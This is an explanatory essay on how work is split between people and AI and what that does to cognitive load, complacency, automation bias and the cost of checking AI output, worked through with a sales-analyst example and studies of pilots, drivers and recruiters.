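# How work is divided between people and AI, and what each division does to the worker's cognitive load

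## Three ways to divide work with AI, and how cognitive load is measured

People divide work with AI in three main ways. In reviewing, the AI produces a draft or recommendation, and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. In delegation, a person specifies a whole task, the AI carries it out unaided, and the person sees the result. In co-writing, the two take turns on the same text or code. Each arrangement gives the person a different job and so a different cognitive load, which is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and working memory. The study of cognitive load grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s on pilots in automated aircraft, which also produced many of the terms and measurement tools still in use.

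One example will serve throughout. An analyst writes a monthly report for a client, a chain of shops, on how sales moved and what to do about it. By hand the report takes her 60 minutes. This is what she does at each step, alone and under each arrangement:

| Step | By hand | Reviewing | Delegation | Co-writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the task | Recalls what the client wants | Asks for a draft, or finds one waiting | Writes out the whole assignment: sources, questions, format, limits | States the aim, adds to it as the text grows |
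| Gather the figures | Pulls them from the sales records | Checks the draft's figures against the records | Nothing | Pulls some, asks the AI for others |
| Analyse them | Works out what changed and why | Follows the draft's reasoning, looks for gaps | Nothing | Tries out explanations with the AI |
| Decide what to recommend | Weighs the options | Accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation | Nothing | Picks among suggestions, adds her own |
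| Write | Writes | Edits | Nothing | Writes a passage, reads the AI's next one, corrects it, carries on |
| Finish | Rereads and sends | Approves and sends | Reads the result as closely as she sees fit | Rereads the whole and sends |

Delegation is attractive because the analyst does nothing while the AI produces the report, but this also means she hasn't seen how it was made. Reviewing causes a milder form of this problem, because she has to reconstruct from a finished page an argument she would otherwise have built herself. Co-writing mostly avoids the problem, but she has to switch between writing and judging throughout. How many of the 60 minutes she saves depends on how much effort it takes to check the AI's work, which varies a lot between kinds of task.

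These ways of dividing work can overlap. If the analyst hands the whole job to an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions and finish a task) and then checks the result line by line before sending it, she has both delegated the work and reviewed it.

### Autonomy and initiative

Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, sorts these arrangements by autonomy, which is how independently the AI works, and initiative, which is whether it waits for the person or starts on its own. Each can be low or high, which gives four patterns. In Instruction, both are low, and the person asks a chatbot for one thing at a time. Delegation combines high autonomy with low initiative. Assistance combines low autonomy with high initiative, so the AI starts a small supporting job unasked, such as commenting on the claims in whatever the writer has just changed. In Co-Creation, both are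 high.

Delegation means nearly the same thing in Weiss's scheme as in the table above. Co-writing fits three of Weiss's patterns, depending on how it is done. It is Instruction if the analyst prompts for each paragraph, Assistance if the software offers the next sentence before she asks, and Co-Creation if the software is free to reorganise her report. Weiss has no pattern for reviewing, which probably can't have a single position on these axes because a draft can arrive on request or unasked, and can cover one sentence or forty pages. Work counts as reviewing when a person decides on the output before it is used.

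*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) separates initiative (who starts the task), control (who oversees it) and decision-making (who has the final word). It then assigns roles by a task's risk and complexity. Simple, low-risk work goes to an autonomous AI, routine but risky work needs a person overseeing it, and complex, low-risk work suits a partnership. These three correspond fairly well to delegation, reviewing and co-writing. For work that is both complex and risky, the paper proposes that the person lead and the AI criticise, which reverses the roles in reviewing. The scheme is a proposal pieced together from other people's findings, so it is more useful for describing ways to divide work than for deciding which one to use.

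Weiss also says people should delegate a task only when it is self-contained and well understood, and when they have already learned, through rounds of instruction, how to put it into words. An analyst who has never spelled out what a client cares about is not ready to delegate that client's report. The drawback of delegation is that the person disengages from the output, so Weiss recommends checking a selection of the results and taking back authority when they are not good enough. This advice assumes a domain expert who can judge quality, so it doesn't apply to a trainee.

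### Stages and levels of automation

An older scheme, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), starts from the worker's own thinking and divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate any of these stages, each to a different extent. *What to Automate* (2013) defines the type of automation as the mental function that the machine supports, and the level as how person and machine divide control.

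Researchers usually describe levels of automation with a ten-step scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, which closely matches reviewing. From level 7 upward it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Researchers combine stage and level into the degree of automation, which is higher when a machine performs more of a task or performs later stages of it. Software that only collects the analyst's sales figures has a low degree of automation. Software that recommends closing a shop has a higher degree, and an agent that emails the recommendation to the client has the highest of the three.

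The stages are useful because they separate different jobs that are all called "checking the AI". If the AI only gathered the figures, the analyst still does the analysis and has a fair chance of noticing a wrong figure as she works. If it also analysed them and made a recommendation, she receives a conclusion, and her own work doesn't require her to look at the figures. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

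Researchers dispute how well such models describe real operators. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the field should move away from constrained, artificial situations. The stages remain a good vocabulary, but predictions based on them need to be checked against actual workplaces.

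### Cognitive load

Cognitive load theory comes from research on teaching. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) starts from the limits of working memory, which can process only a few new pieces of information at a time. These limits effectively disappear for material a person has already organised in long-term memory. In the paper's example, a fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item, while somebody learning to read English has to process a series of separate marks.

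They derive two kinds of load from this. Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the task itself, which depends on how many interacting elements a person must hold in mind at once and what that person already knows. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented and what the procedure makes the person do. Suppose the shops' sales fell because a promotion ended, a branch closed and prices rose, and each made the others worse. Keeping track of how these causes interact is intrinsic load. If the AI's draft spreads the explanation over six wordy pages, with the figures in a separate file that the analyst must keep switching to, the extra work is extraneous load, which a better layout would remove.

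An AI assistant can add extraneous load. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), 13 people took a timed test with a plain assistant and with one that adapted its answers to their expertise. With the adaptive assistant, they reported slightly less time pressure and effort, but average mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31 and frustration from 3.69 to 3.84. The paper suggests that long answers and slow replies caused the increases, as the theory would predict, but differences this small among 13 people could easily be due to chance.

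Because intrinsic load depends on knowledge, the same help can lighten one person's work and not another's. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) compared six intermediate users with six professionals, each working with and without controls that an AI had assembled. With the controls, average mental demand fell from 4.50 to 2.50 for the intermediates and rose from 2.33 to 2.83 for the professionals. This sample is also tiny and exploratory, but the pattern resembles one that Sweller and colleagues report from classrooms, where worked examples help novices but become a redundant burden as the same students gain expertise. A junior analyst may welcome an explanation of seasonal adjustment in the middle of the draft, but her senior colleague has to read past it.

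Too little load does harm as well. An analyst who has approved forty good AI drafts in a row has little reason to read the forty-first closely, a drift that researchers call automation complacency. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) describes one school of researchers that infers workload from performance, on the assumption that people do badly when workload is too high or too low. On that assumption, bad work alone cannot show whether the load was too high or too low, so a separate measure of load is necessary.

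### What the measures pick up and what they miss

The most popular measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. NASA now calls it the "gold standard" for subjective workload. Three of its six scales cover the task's mental, physical and temporal demands (temporal demand is time pressure). The other three, effort, frustration and performance (how well the person thinks it went), cover how the person coped.

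NASA's manual for the computerised version sets out the scoring. After the task the person rates each scale from 0 to 100. The person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. Then:

overall workload = (the sum of each weight × its rating) ÷ 15

The sum is divided by 15 because the weights always add up to 15. *Weight watchers* points out that the pairwise method gives people no direct way to call two scales equally important, and that consistent answers allow only one order of importance. A perfectly consistent person therefore always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top scale gets a third of the total weight, even if the person considers it only slightly more important than the next, and the bottom scale gets none.

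Many researchers skip the weights and use only the ratings, a version called the "raw" TLX. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) found no significant advantage in using the raw version and argues that the full procedure provides insights that are lost without the weights. It also cites a warning by Kosch and colleagues that a single total may hide the individual sources of load.

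Workload can also be measured several times within a single sitting. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), people who tried out an AI research tool filled in the raw version of the questionnaire after every step. Mental demand averaged 2.06 on a seven-point scale for the introductory task, 3.06 for setting up a search and 3.83 for labelling posts by hand. A single form at the end would have merged these three scores into one, and that score would probably have been too high. Sweller and colleagues describe two studies in which a single rating of effort after a learning or test phase always exceeded the average of ratings given along the way.

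The performance scale runs backwards, with high numbers for doing badly. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that this reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers. Researchers also handle it differently. The social media study interprets a high performance score as confidence, while the image-editing study flipped the scale so that a higher score meant more workload.

A deeper objection is that researchers haven't settled what the questionnaire measures. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. They also compared NASA-TLX with a newer questionnaire in an experiment on a typical computer task, and found little evidence that the two agreed or were sensitive to the differences that matter to designers. Sweller and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a simple self-rating of mental effort is as valid and reliable as physiological measures,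 and better at registering small differences. The disagreement is partly about different scales and tasks (students learning versus people using software). Still, it is safer to compare conditions within one study, scale by scale, than to compare scores across papers, such as a 57 in one and a 48 in another.

Researchers can also measure load without asking people how they feel, by giving them a second task. The analyst taps a steady rhythm with her foot while she reads the draft, and if the rhythm falters, the draft is presumably taking up more of her working memory. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that tapping is itself a load and can disturb the work. The method also cannot separate intrinsic from extraneous load.

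Physiological sensors take readings throughout the task. Eye trackers record pupil size, blinks and gaze position, although Sweller and colleagues mention a study in which pupils widened with load in young adults but not in old ones. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp, and researchers often use the ratio of slow theta waves to faster alpha waves as a sign of load. EEG is good at showing when load changes. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) followed four people and found that during ordinary chat with an AI, the ratio rose and fell with the cycle of writing, waiting, reading and evaluating.

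Physiological measures of cognitive load are hard to interpret. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), students at two universities programmed with and without AI while wearing several sensors. With AI, their theta/alpha ratio was lower in the first task only, and they blinked more often in the second task only. Skin conductance and heart rate variability did not distinguish the conditions. Burelli and colleagues interpret the two differences as a sign of reduced engagement, since the students had handed part of the thinking to the AI. That may be right, but a low reading would look much the same whether the work had become easy or the student had stopped checking it, and that difference matters to anyone responsible for the code.

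Time logs are the simplest measure. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, and splits AI-assisted time into writing the prompt, waiting for the answer and reading it. People spent an average of 48.7 seconds on prompting and 37.6 seconds on the response. AI made them 10 seconds slower on the easiest versions of the tasks. This fits research on teamwork, where Sweller and colleagues call the effort of communicating and coordinating "transaction costs". That effort makes groups worse than individuals at easy learning tasks but is worthwhile on hard ones.

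Logs also let researchers check people's predictions and memories of how long work takes, though they don't record how hard the work was. Participants in one of Yu and colleagues' studies predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools available at the time, but afterwards believed they had been 20% faster.

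### Less time and more load

In an example with invented numbers, the analyst takes 60 minutes to write the report by hand and 40 minutes to review an AI draft. She rates the report after each task.

| Scale | Weight | By hand, 60 minutes | Reviewing, 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 55 | 75 |
| Effort | 4 | 55 | 60 |
| Temporal demand | 3 | 50 | 35 |
| Performance (higher is worse) | 2 | 30 | 45 |
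| Frustration | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Overall workload | | 48.7 | 57.3 |

By hand the weighted ratings add up to 730, and 730 ÷ 15 is 48.7. For reviewing they add up to 860, which gives 57.3. She has saved a third of her time and feels less rushed, yet her workload score is up by almost nine points. (The example keeps one set of weights for simplicity. NASA's manual asks for fresh weights when tasks are distinctly different, and writing and reviewing arguably are.)

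The hour by hand included easy stretches, such as copying figures into a table or typing the standard opening. The AI took those over, and what remains is nearly all judgement about whether the figures are right, the explanations hold and the client would accept the report. The score reflects how demanding the work felt, not the total demand over time, so a shorter task can score higher. Whether she is better off depends on what she does with the 20 minutes she saved. If she rests or does something light, she probably is. If her manager fills them with more drafts, she goes from eight reports in an eight-hour day to twelve, without the easy stretches.

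Studies show that cognitive load can rise or fall without a matching change in time. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, people doing a creative task with AI reported more effort, frustration and mental demand (61.7 against 53.2) than a control group, but no significant difference in time pressure. When Yu and colleagues assigned people to work with AI or alone, reported effort was lower with AI (1.74 against 2.36 on a seven-point scale), but the time saved was negligible.

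A higher workload score is not always a bad sign. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2024 eye-tracking study of programmers checking AI-written code. Those who knew where the code came from performed better but also reported more workload.

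## Why people stop watching a machine that usually works

Automation complacency is the drift into watching a usually reliable machine too little. Most of the evidence suggests that it comes from limited attention rather than a character flaw. When several things compete for people's attention, they can easily save some by watching a working machine less.

A person has several tasks at once, one of them automated, and can look at only one at a time. Some of the others go wrong within seconds if nobody attends to them, while the automated one nearly always looks fine. So the person gradually checks it less often and spends the time on the other tasks, which go better as a result. As long as the machine works, checking it less causes no visible problems, so nothing prompts the person to check it more often again, and they are probably looking at something else when it does fail.

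In January an analyst compares every figure in the AI's draft report with the sales records, and all of them match. By March, with client emails piling up, she compares a handful, and by June only the total. In July the AI counts one branch twice and leaves another out. The total still looks plausible, and she sends the report. Until then her reports were as good as those of a colleague who checked everything, so her manager couldn't have told from them that she was checking less.

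### Two hours in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

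After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people stop looking at anything that behaves the same way for long enough, and a change in its behavior gives them a reason to look again.

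When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. This suggests that they missed failures at other times because they were busy, not because they couldn't see them. By the same logic, an analyst who sets aside an hour to check drafts should catch more errors than one who checks them between phone calls.

### Following bad advice

Many machines, including most AI assistants, give advice instead of running a process. The corresponding problem with these machines is automation bias, which means following wrong advice (a commission error) or failing to act because the machine gave no warning (an omission error).

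*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which had mostly been studied separately. In their model, characteristics of the person, the situation and the machine interact to determine how much attention the automated task receives, and complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of too little attention. People who don't pay enough attention to a process that a machine runs miss its malfunctions (complacency), and people who don't pay enough attention to the evidence behind a machine's recommendations accept wrong ones (automation bias).

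The review found that experts, like beginners, show both complacency and automation bias. It also found that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

Seeing a machine fail does seem to help, though. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants in one study and 75% in another acted on it. Those who did had generally not looked at the readings they needed to verify the diagnosis. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training. In the paper's own second experiment,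 failures affected people more than a run of good advice did. This is compatible with the 2010 review if telling people that a machine can fail does little, while letting them see it fail makes them more careful but doesn't fully prevent the problem.

That experiment also suggested three ways someone can end up following wrong advice. If the AI's draft says sales fell at a branch where they rose, the analyst might not open the sales records at all. She might open them, see that they disagree with the draft, and decide that the AI must have had newer data. Or she might look straight at the right number without noticing that it contradicts the draft, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of the files she opened would show the first error but not the other two.

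### Rare errors are harder to see

One reason people can look at something and miss it is that it rarely appears. In a 2005 study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that the rarer a target was, the more often searchers missed it, even though they were deliberately looking for it. This prevalence effect matters for people such as baggage screeners and radiologists, who spend most of their time looking at images with nothing wrong in them.

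Someone searching suitcases for weapons has to decide when to stop looking at each one. If nearly every suitcase has been harmless, "nothing here" has nearly always been the right answer, and the searcher is tempted to settle on it sooner. They take a vague shape for an umbrella handle, when they would have looked again if weapons had been common. This happens even without a competing task, which seems to conflict with the 1993 finding that people with only one task caught failures efficiently. The difference may arise because a malfunction on an instrument panel is easier to recognise than a knife in a cluttered bag. An error in an AI's fluent paragraph is probably also hard to recognise.

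The effect has an unwelcome consequence for anyone who checks AI work, because each improvement in the AI makes its remaining errors rarer. Whether this cancels the improvement is a matter of arithmetic. With invented numbers, suppose the AI makes a serious error in 100 drafts out of 1,000 and the analyst misses 10% of them:

| Drafts with an error, out of 1,000 | Share of errors she misses | Errors that reach the client |
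|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

If a new version of the AI halves the errors and her miss rate triples, the client receives more errors than before. If it cuts the errors by 90%, the client can't end up worse off, even if she stops checking completely. So modest improvements are riskier than large ones, at least when all errors are about equally serious.

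### The higher the tree

Performance may depend on how much of the job a machine does, as well as on how rarely it fails. Many researchers expect a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. A more highly automated version should make the surgeon faster and more accurate, but the surgeon should also do worse if the system makes an error.

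Three of the four researchers behind that article had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating two conditions as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They scored how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (more automation always went with a lower result) to +1 (always with a higher one), and averaged the scores across experiments.

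| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It is the proposed link between the two halves of the trade-off, because people who have lost track of a process can't take it over quickly.

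All four averages are in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The benefit in normal running is clear. The results for workload and situation awareness are right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the experiments behind them disagree a lot. Workload rose strongly with automation in two experiments, fell in six, and showed no relation in four. The method also discards the size of every effect, so a correlation of −0.34 doesn't measure how much worse people became.

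The most influential finding concerned the boundary between automation that informs a person and automation that chooses for them. An AI that explains why the shops' sales fell is informing, while recommending that a branch be closed counts as choosing. In the six experiments that compared conditions across this boundary, the correlation with normal performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that making a choice yourself forces you to understand the situation, and you need that understanding when the machine stops.

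The −0.90 is less decisive than it looks, because it comes from just two of the six experiments. The others didn't measure how people coped by hand after a breakdown. Both experiments came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. In one of them, by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students ran the life-support simulation with no aid or with one of three. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and the most automated also carried out the repairs once the student approved. Only students who used the aid that carried out the repairs had trouble returning to manual work. This would put the boundary a stage later, between recommending and acting. Complacency and automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did.

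An older experiment from the same pool, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had a similar result for automation that carries out actions. Thirty people did a control task under various divisions of labour. Automation that carried out decisions helped them most while it worked, but they recovered worse from failures when they had not been carrying out the decisions themselves. Automating the choice among options lowered their workload and raised their situation awareness. So there is reasonable evidence for a trade-off in laboratory tasks, but much weaker evidence about which stage of automation triggers it.

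### The dispute about experts

Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four that did not. In one, airline pilots did better in normal conditions with more automation. In another, air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures. The remaining two used military personnel, and in one of these, more automation made normal performance worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the trade-off might hold for tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that there was little sign of it in complex professional work.

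*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a test in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They worked either without a computerised support system or with one that provided one of three degrees of automation. More automation didn't lower their workload or make them worse at handling a failure. Their situation awareness improved, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it would fall.

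Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important is that the computerised system helping the crew never failed; the fault was in a valve in the plant. The nuclear study therefore tested the equivalent of how well the analyst copes when a client's sales collapse and her AI is working. The lumberjack effect concerns how she copes when the sales are fine and the AI gets them wrong. Good assistance may well help people with the first problem and leave them helpless with the second.

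They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important readings were. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare normal running with failure. It had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. The crews also rated themselves as feeling more out of touch with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance hadn't suffered.

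In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion. They still warn designers that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open in real workplaces and that their meta-analysis included few experts.

The objection about the valve seems right, so the nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning are also right that a handful of experiments with professionals can't support confident design rules, whatever their results. The small-sample objection also applies to the zeros for the air traffic controllers, which could also come from too little data because the ranking method counts every non-significant difference as a tie. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson examined what should count as an automation failure, starting from several airline accidents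 where this was hard to decide.

The 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as beginners. The dispute is about whether a machine's failures are harder for experts to handle when it does more of the job.

### Drivers who look away

Partly automated cars let researchers study monitoring in ordinary people doing a familiar task. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so the driver's job is almost entirely monitoring. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, some on real roads and some in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. It reports differences in standardised units, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

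Overall, mental workload didn't differ between driving by hand and supervising the car (the difference was 0.04), but drivers looked away from the road more when the car was in control (a medium-sized difference of 0.51). Because attention drifted without a measurable drop in workload, managers who wait for people to say their job has become too easy may not notice that attention is slipping.

In studies that gave drivers a second task during both manual and automated driving, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, by 0.58. Without a second task, there was practically no difference. Handing over the steering apparently relieves people mainly when they have something else to do, which is also when they stop watching. Reaction-time results differed slightly, with slower responses under automation, but Vasta and Biondi point out that slow responses can come from too little load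 as well as too much.

Drivers were also more likely to text, use the radio or do other things unrelated to driving, but this depended heavily on where the study took place. The three simulator samples showed a large increase of 0.76, while the seven samples from real roads showed an increase of 0.11, which could be chance. People in a simulator know they can't die, so simulator results may exaggerate how far people disengage when the consequences are real. The same caution applies to students looking after an imaginary space capsule. The finding about glances away from the road is better established, since it didn't differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Vasta and Biondi also found no sign of publication bias in the results for glances, though they did for workload and side tasks.

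Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look for stimulation when supervision becomes boring, much as people reach for their phones at a red light. Experience with the automation may make this worse. In one study they discuss, only drivers who were used to the automation found driving with it less demanding than driving by hand.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether professionals who make judgements with an AI's help stop paying attention, as drivers and pilots do when they monitor physical processes. His explanation applies even without a competing task. A recruiter's effort to read a résumé closely is useful only if it leads them to correct the AI. The better the AI, the less often that happens, and the less reason the recruiter has to try. In his mathematical model, people can therefore get worse results with a good AI than with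 a mediocre one.

A more accurate AI can lead to worse results overall if the recruiter stops correcting it and its improvement is too small to make up for the lost corrections. In a hypothetical example, an AI judges 80 of 100 applicants correctly and an alert recruiter corrects half of its 20 mistakes, bringing the total to 90. A better AI gets 88 right, but the recruiter relaxes and corrects nothing, so the total falls to 88. If the AI gets 95 right, the total is 95 even without any corrections from the recruiter.

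Dell'Acqua tested the model with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. He registered the plan in advance and gave a random subset of the recruiters an algorithm's recommendations (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, abstract). The recruiters had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, according to a book passage quoted in a blog post by Jason Collins (2024). The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check each judgement against a right answer.

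The results matched the model's prediction. According to Big Think's summary, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI. They also didn't improve over time, while recruiters with the weaker AI got better at working with it.

This is some of the most direct evidence that better AI can make people less careful, and it comes from professionals doing something close to their normal work. But it is one experiment, with AI from before the current generation, and it doesn't establish a general rule that weaker AI is better. Collins asks in the title of his post whether it is "better when the human is asleep at the wheel". With a sufficiently good AI it could be, because an alert recruiter may overrule correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. The experiment does show that an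 employer can't predict the quality of the final decisions from the AI's accuracy and the recruiter's usual diligence, because that diligence changes with the quality of the AI.

### When looking less is the right decision

All of this assumes that people should have checked the machine more often. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were calling people complacent simply because they had missed something. Anyone who divides attention among several tasks will miss some failures, even if they divide it perfectly. People may also be right to check a reliable machine less often. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out the best rate of checking and then show that people check less often than that.

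For the analyst this calculation is fairly simple. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, *d* the chance that she catches the error if she checks, *L* the cost of letting it through and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that reaches the client takes 300 minutes of apologies and corrections. Checking breaks even when *p* is 10 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or about 4%. If the AI makes a serious error in one draft out of ten, she should check them all. If it makes one in fifty, she saves time on average by sending the drafts unchecked, and one wrong draft doesn't by itself show that she was complacent. But if an error could lose her the client, a loss equivalent to 3,000 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, and skipping the check at one error in fifty becomes a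 bad mistake.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* did a calculation of this kind for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigned a penalty to each way of distributing attention and looked for the lowest. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which counts against the idea that a more reliable machine always deserves fewer looks. A change in reliability can leave the best strategy the same if it doesn't cross a threshold. With a threshold of 4%, for example, the analyst should check every draft whether the AI's error rate is 10% or 5%.

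Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less so. Their poor monitoring therefore had some other cause, perhaps that they were still learning how to share their attention among the tasks. This is a good argument for Moray and Inagaki's standard, since a count of missed failures alone would have led to a wrong diagnosis of complacency.

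The objection doesn't rule out complacency altogether. Drivers who look away from the road for too long take a risk far greater than any benefit from the glance, and the recruiters with better AI made worse decisions at the job they were hired to do. The calculation also requires the analyst to know *p*, the rate at which the AI makes errors. She learns this by checking its drafts, so the less she checks, the more outdated her information becomes. The rate can change when the supplier updates the AI or when a client changes the format of its sales records.

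Suppose she has sensibly cut back to checking one draft in ten, and an update then raises the error rate to 10%. The chance that a given draft has an error, that she checks it, and that she catches the error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.8%. On average, it will take 125 drafts for her to catch the first error. At twelve drafts a day, that is about two working weeks, during which roughly a dozen wrong reports will have gone to clients.

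## How the structure of a task sets the cost of checking AI work

Verification effort is the time and attention a person needs to check whether an AI's output is right. It can differ greatly between tasks that take equally long by hand. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Summarising a long legal judgment might also take an hour, but a person has to read the judgment to check whether an AI's summary left out anything important. An AI equally good at both tasks saves nearly the whole hour on the sudoku and perhaps ten minutes on the summary.

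### The expected cost of an AI draft

The previous section compared the cost of a check with the cost of the errors it prevents. To decide whether to use the AI at all, the analyst also has to count the time she spends instructing it and repairing its work. Her expected cost per report, in minutes, is

*s* + *c* + *p* × *d* × *r* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *m*

As before, *p* is the chance of a serious error, *d* the chance that she catches it and *c* the time she spends checking. She also spends time *s* specifying the task and time *r* repairing an error if she catches one. The loss from an error she misses is *m* (called *L* in the previous section).

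Suppose, with invented numbers, that she needs 5 minutes to specify the report and 15 to check the AI's draft. One draft in five has a serious error, and she catches 70% of these errors. A repair takes 30 minutes, and a missed error takes up 120. The table shows her average total time per report, and how it changes if she checks badly, slowly or not at all.

| How she checks | Specifying | Checking | Repairs | Missed errors | Total |
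|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, catches 70% | 5 | 15 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 31.4 |
| 15 minutes, catches 30% | 5 | 15 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 38.6 |
| 45 minutes, catches 70% | 5 | 45 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 61.4 |
| No check | 5 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 29.0 |

Writing the report without AI takes her 60 minutes, so a quick and competent check saves her almost half an hour. If the same check catches only 30% of errors, it saves her about 7 minutes less. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, she would be better off writing the report herself.

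Not checking takes the least time of the options in the table. A missed error adds 90 minutes more than a repair does, so the 15-minute check prevents an average loss of only 0.2 × 0.7 × 90, or 12.6 minutes. The check saves time on average once a missed error adds more than about 137 minutes. If a missed error adds 300 minutes, as in the previous section's example, the total is 42.2 minutes with the check and 65 without it. An analyst would then be better off not using the AI than using it without checking.

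The comparison slightly favors writing by hand, because it assumes that the analyst makes no mistakes of her own. If one in twenty of her own reports contained an error that added 120 minutes of work, writing by hand would take 66 minutes on average, and even the 45-minute check would be worthwhile. However, the formula treats every minute as equally tiring, and checking may be more demanding than copying figures. The value of *d* also varies, since people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare.

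A better AI mainly lowers *p*. The other numbers depend heavily on the task and on who does the checking.

### Right answers and matters of taste

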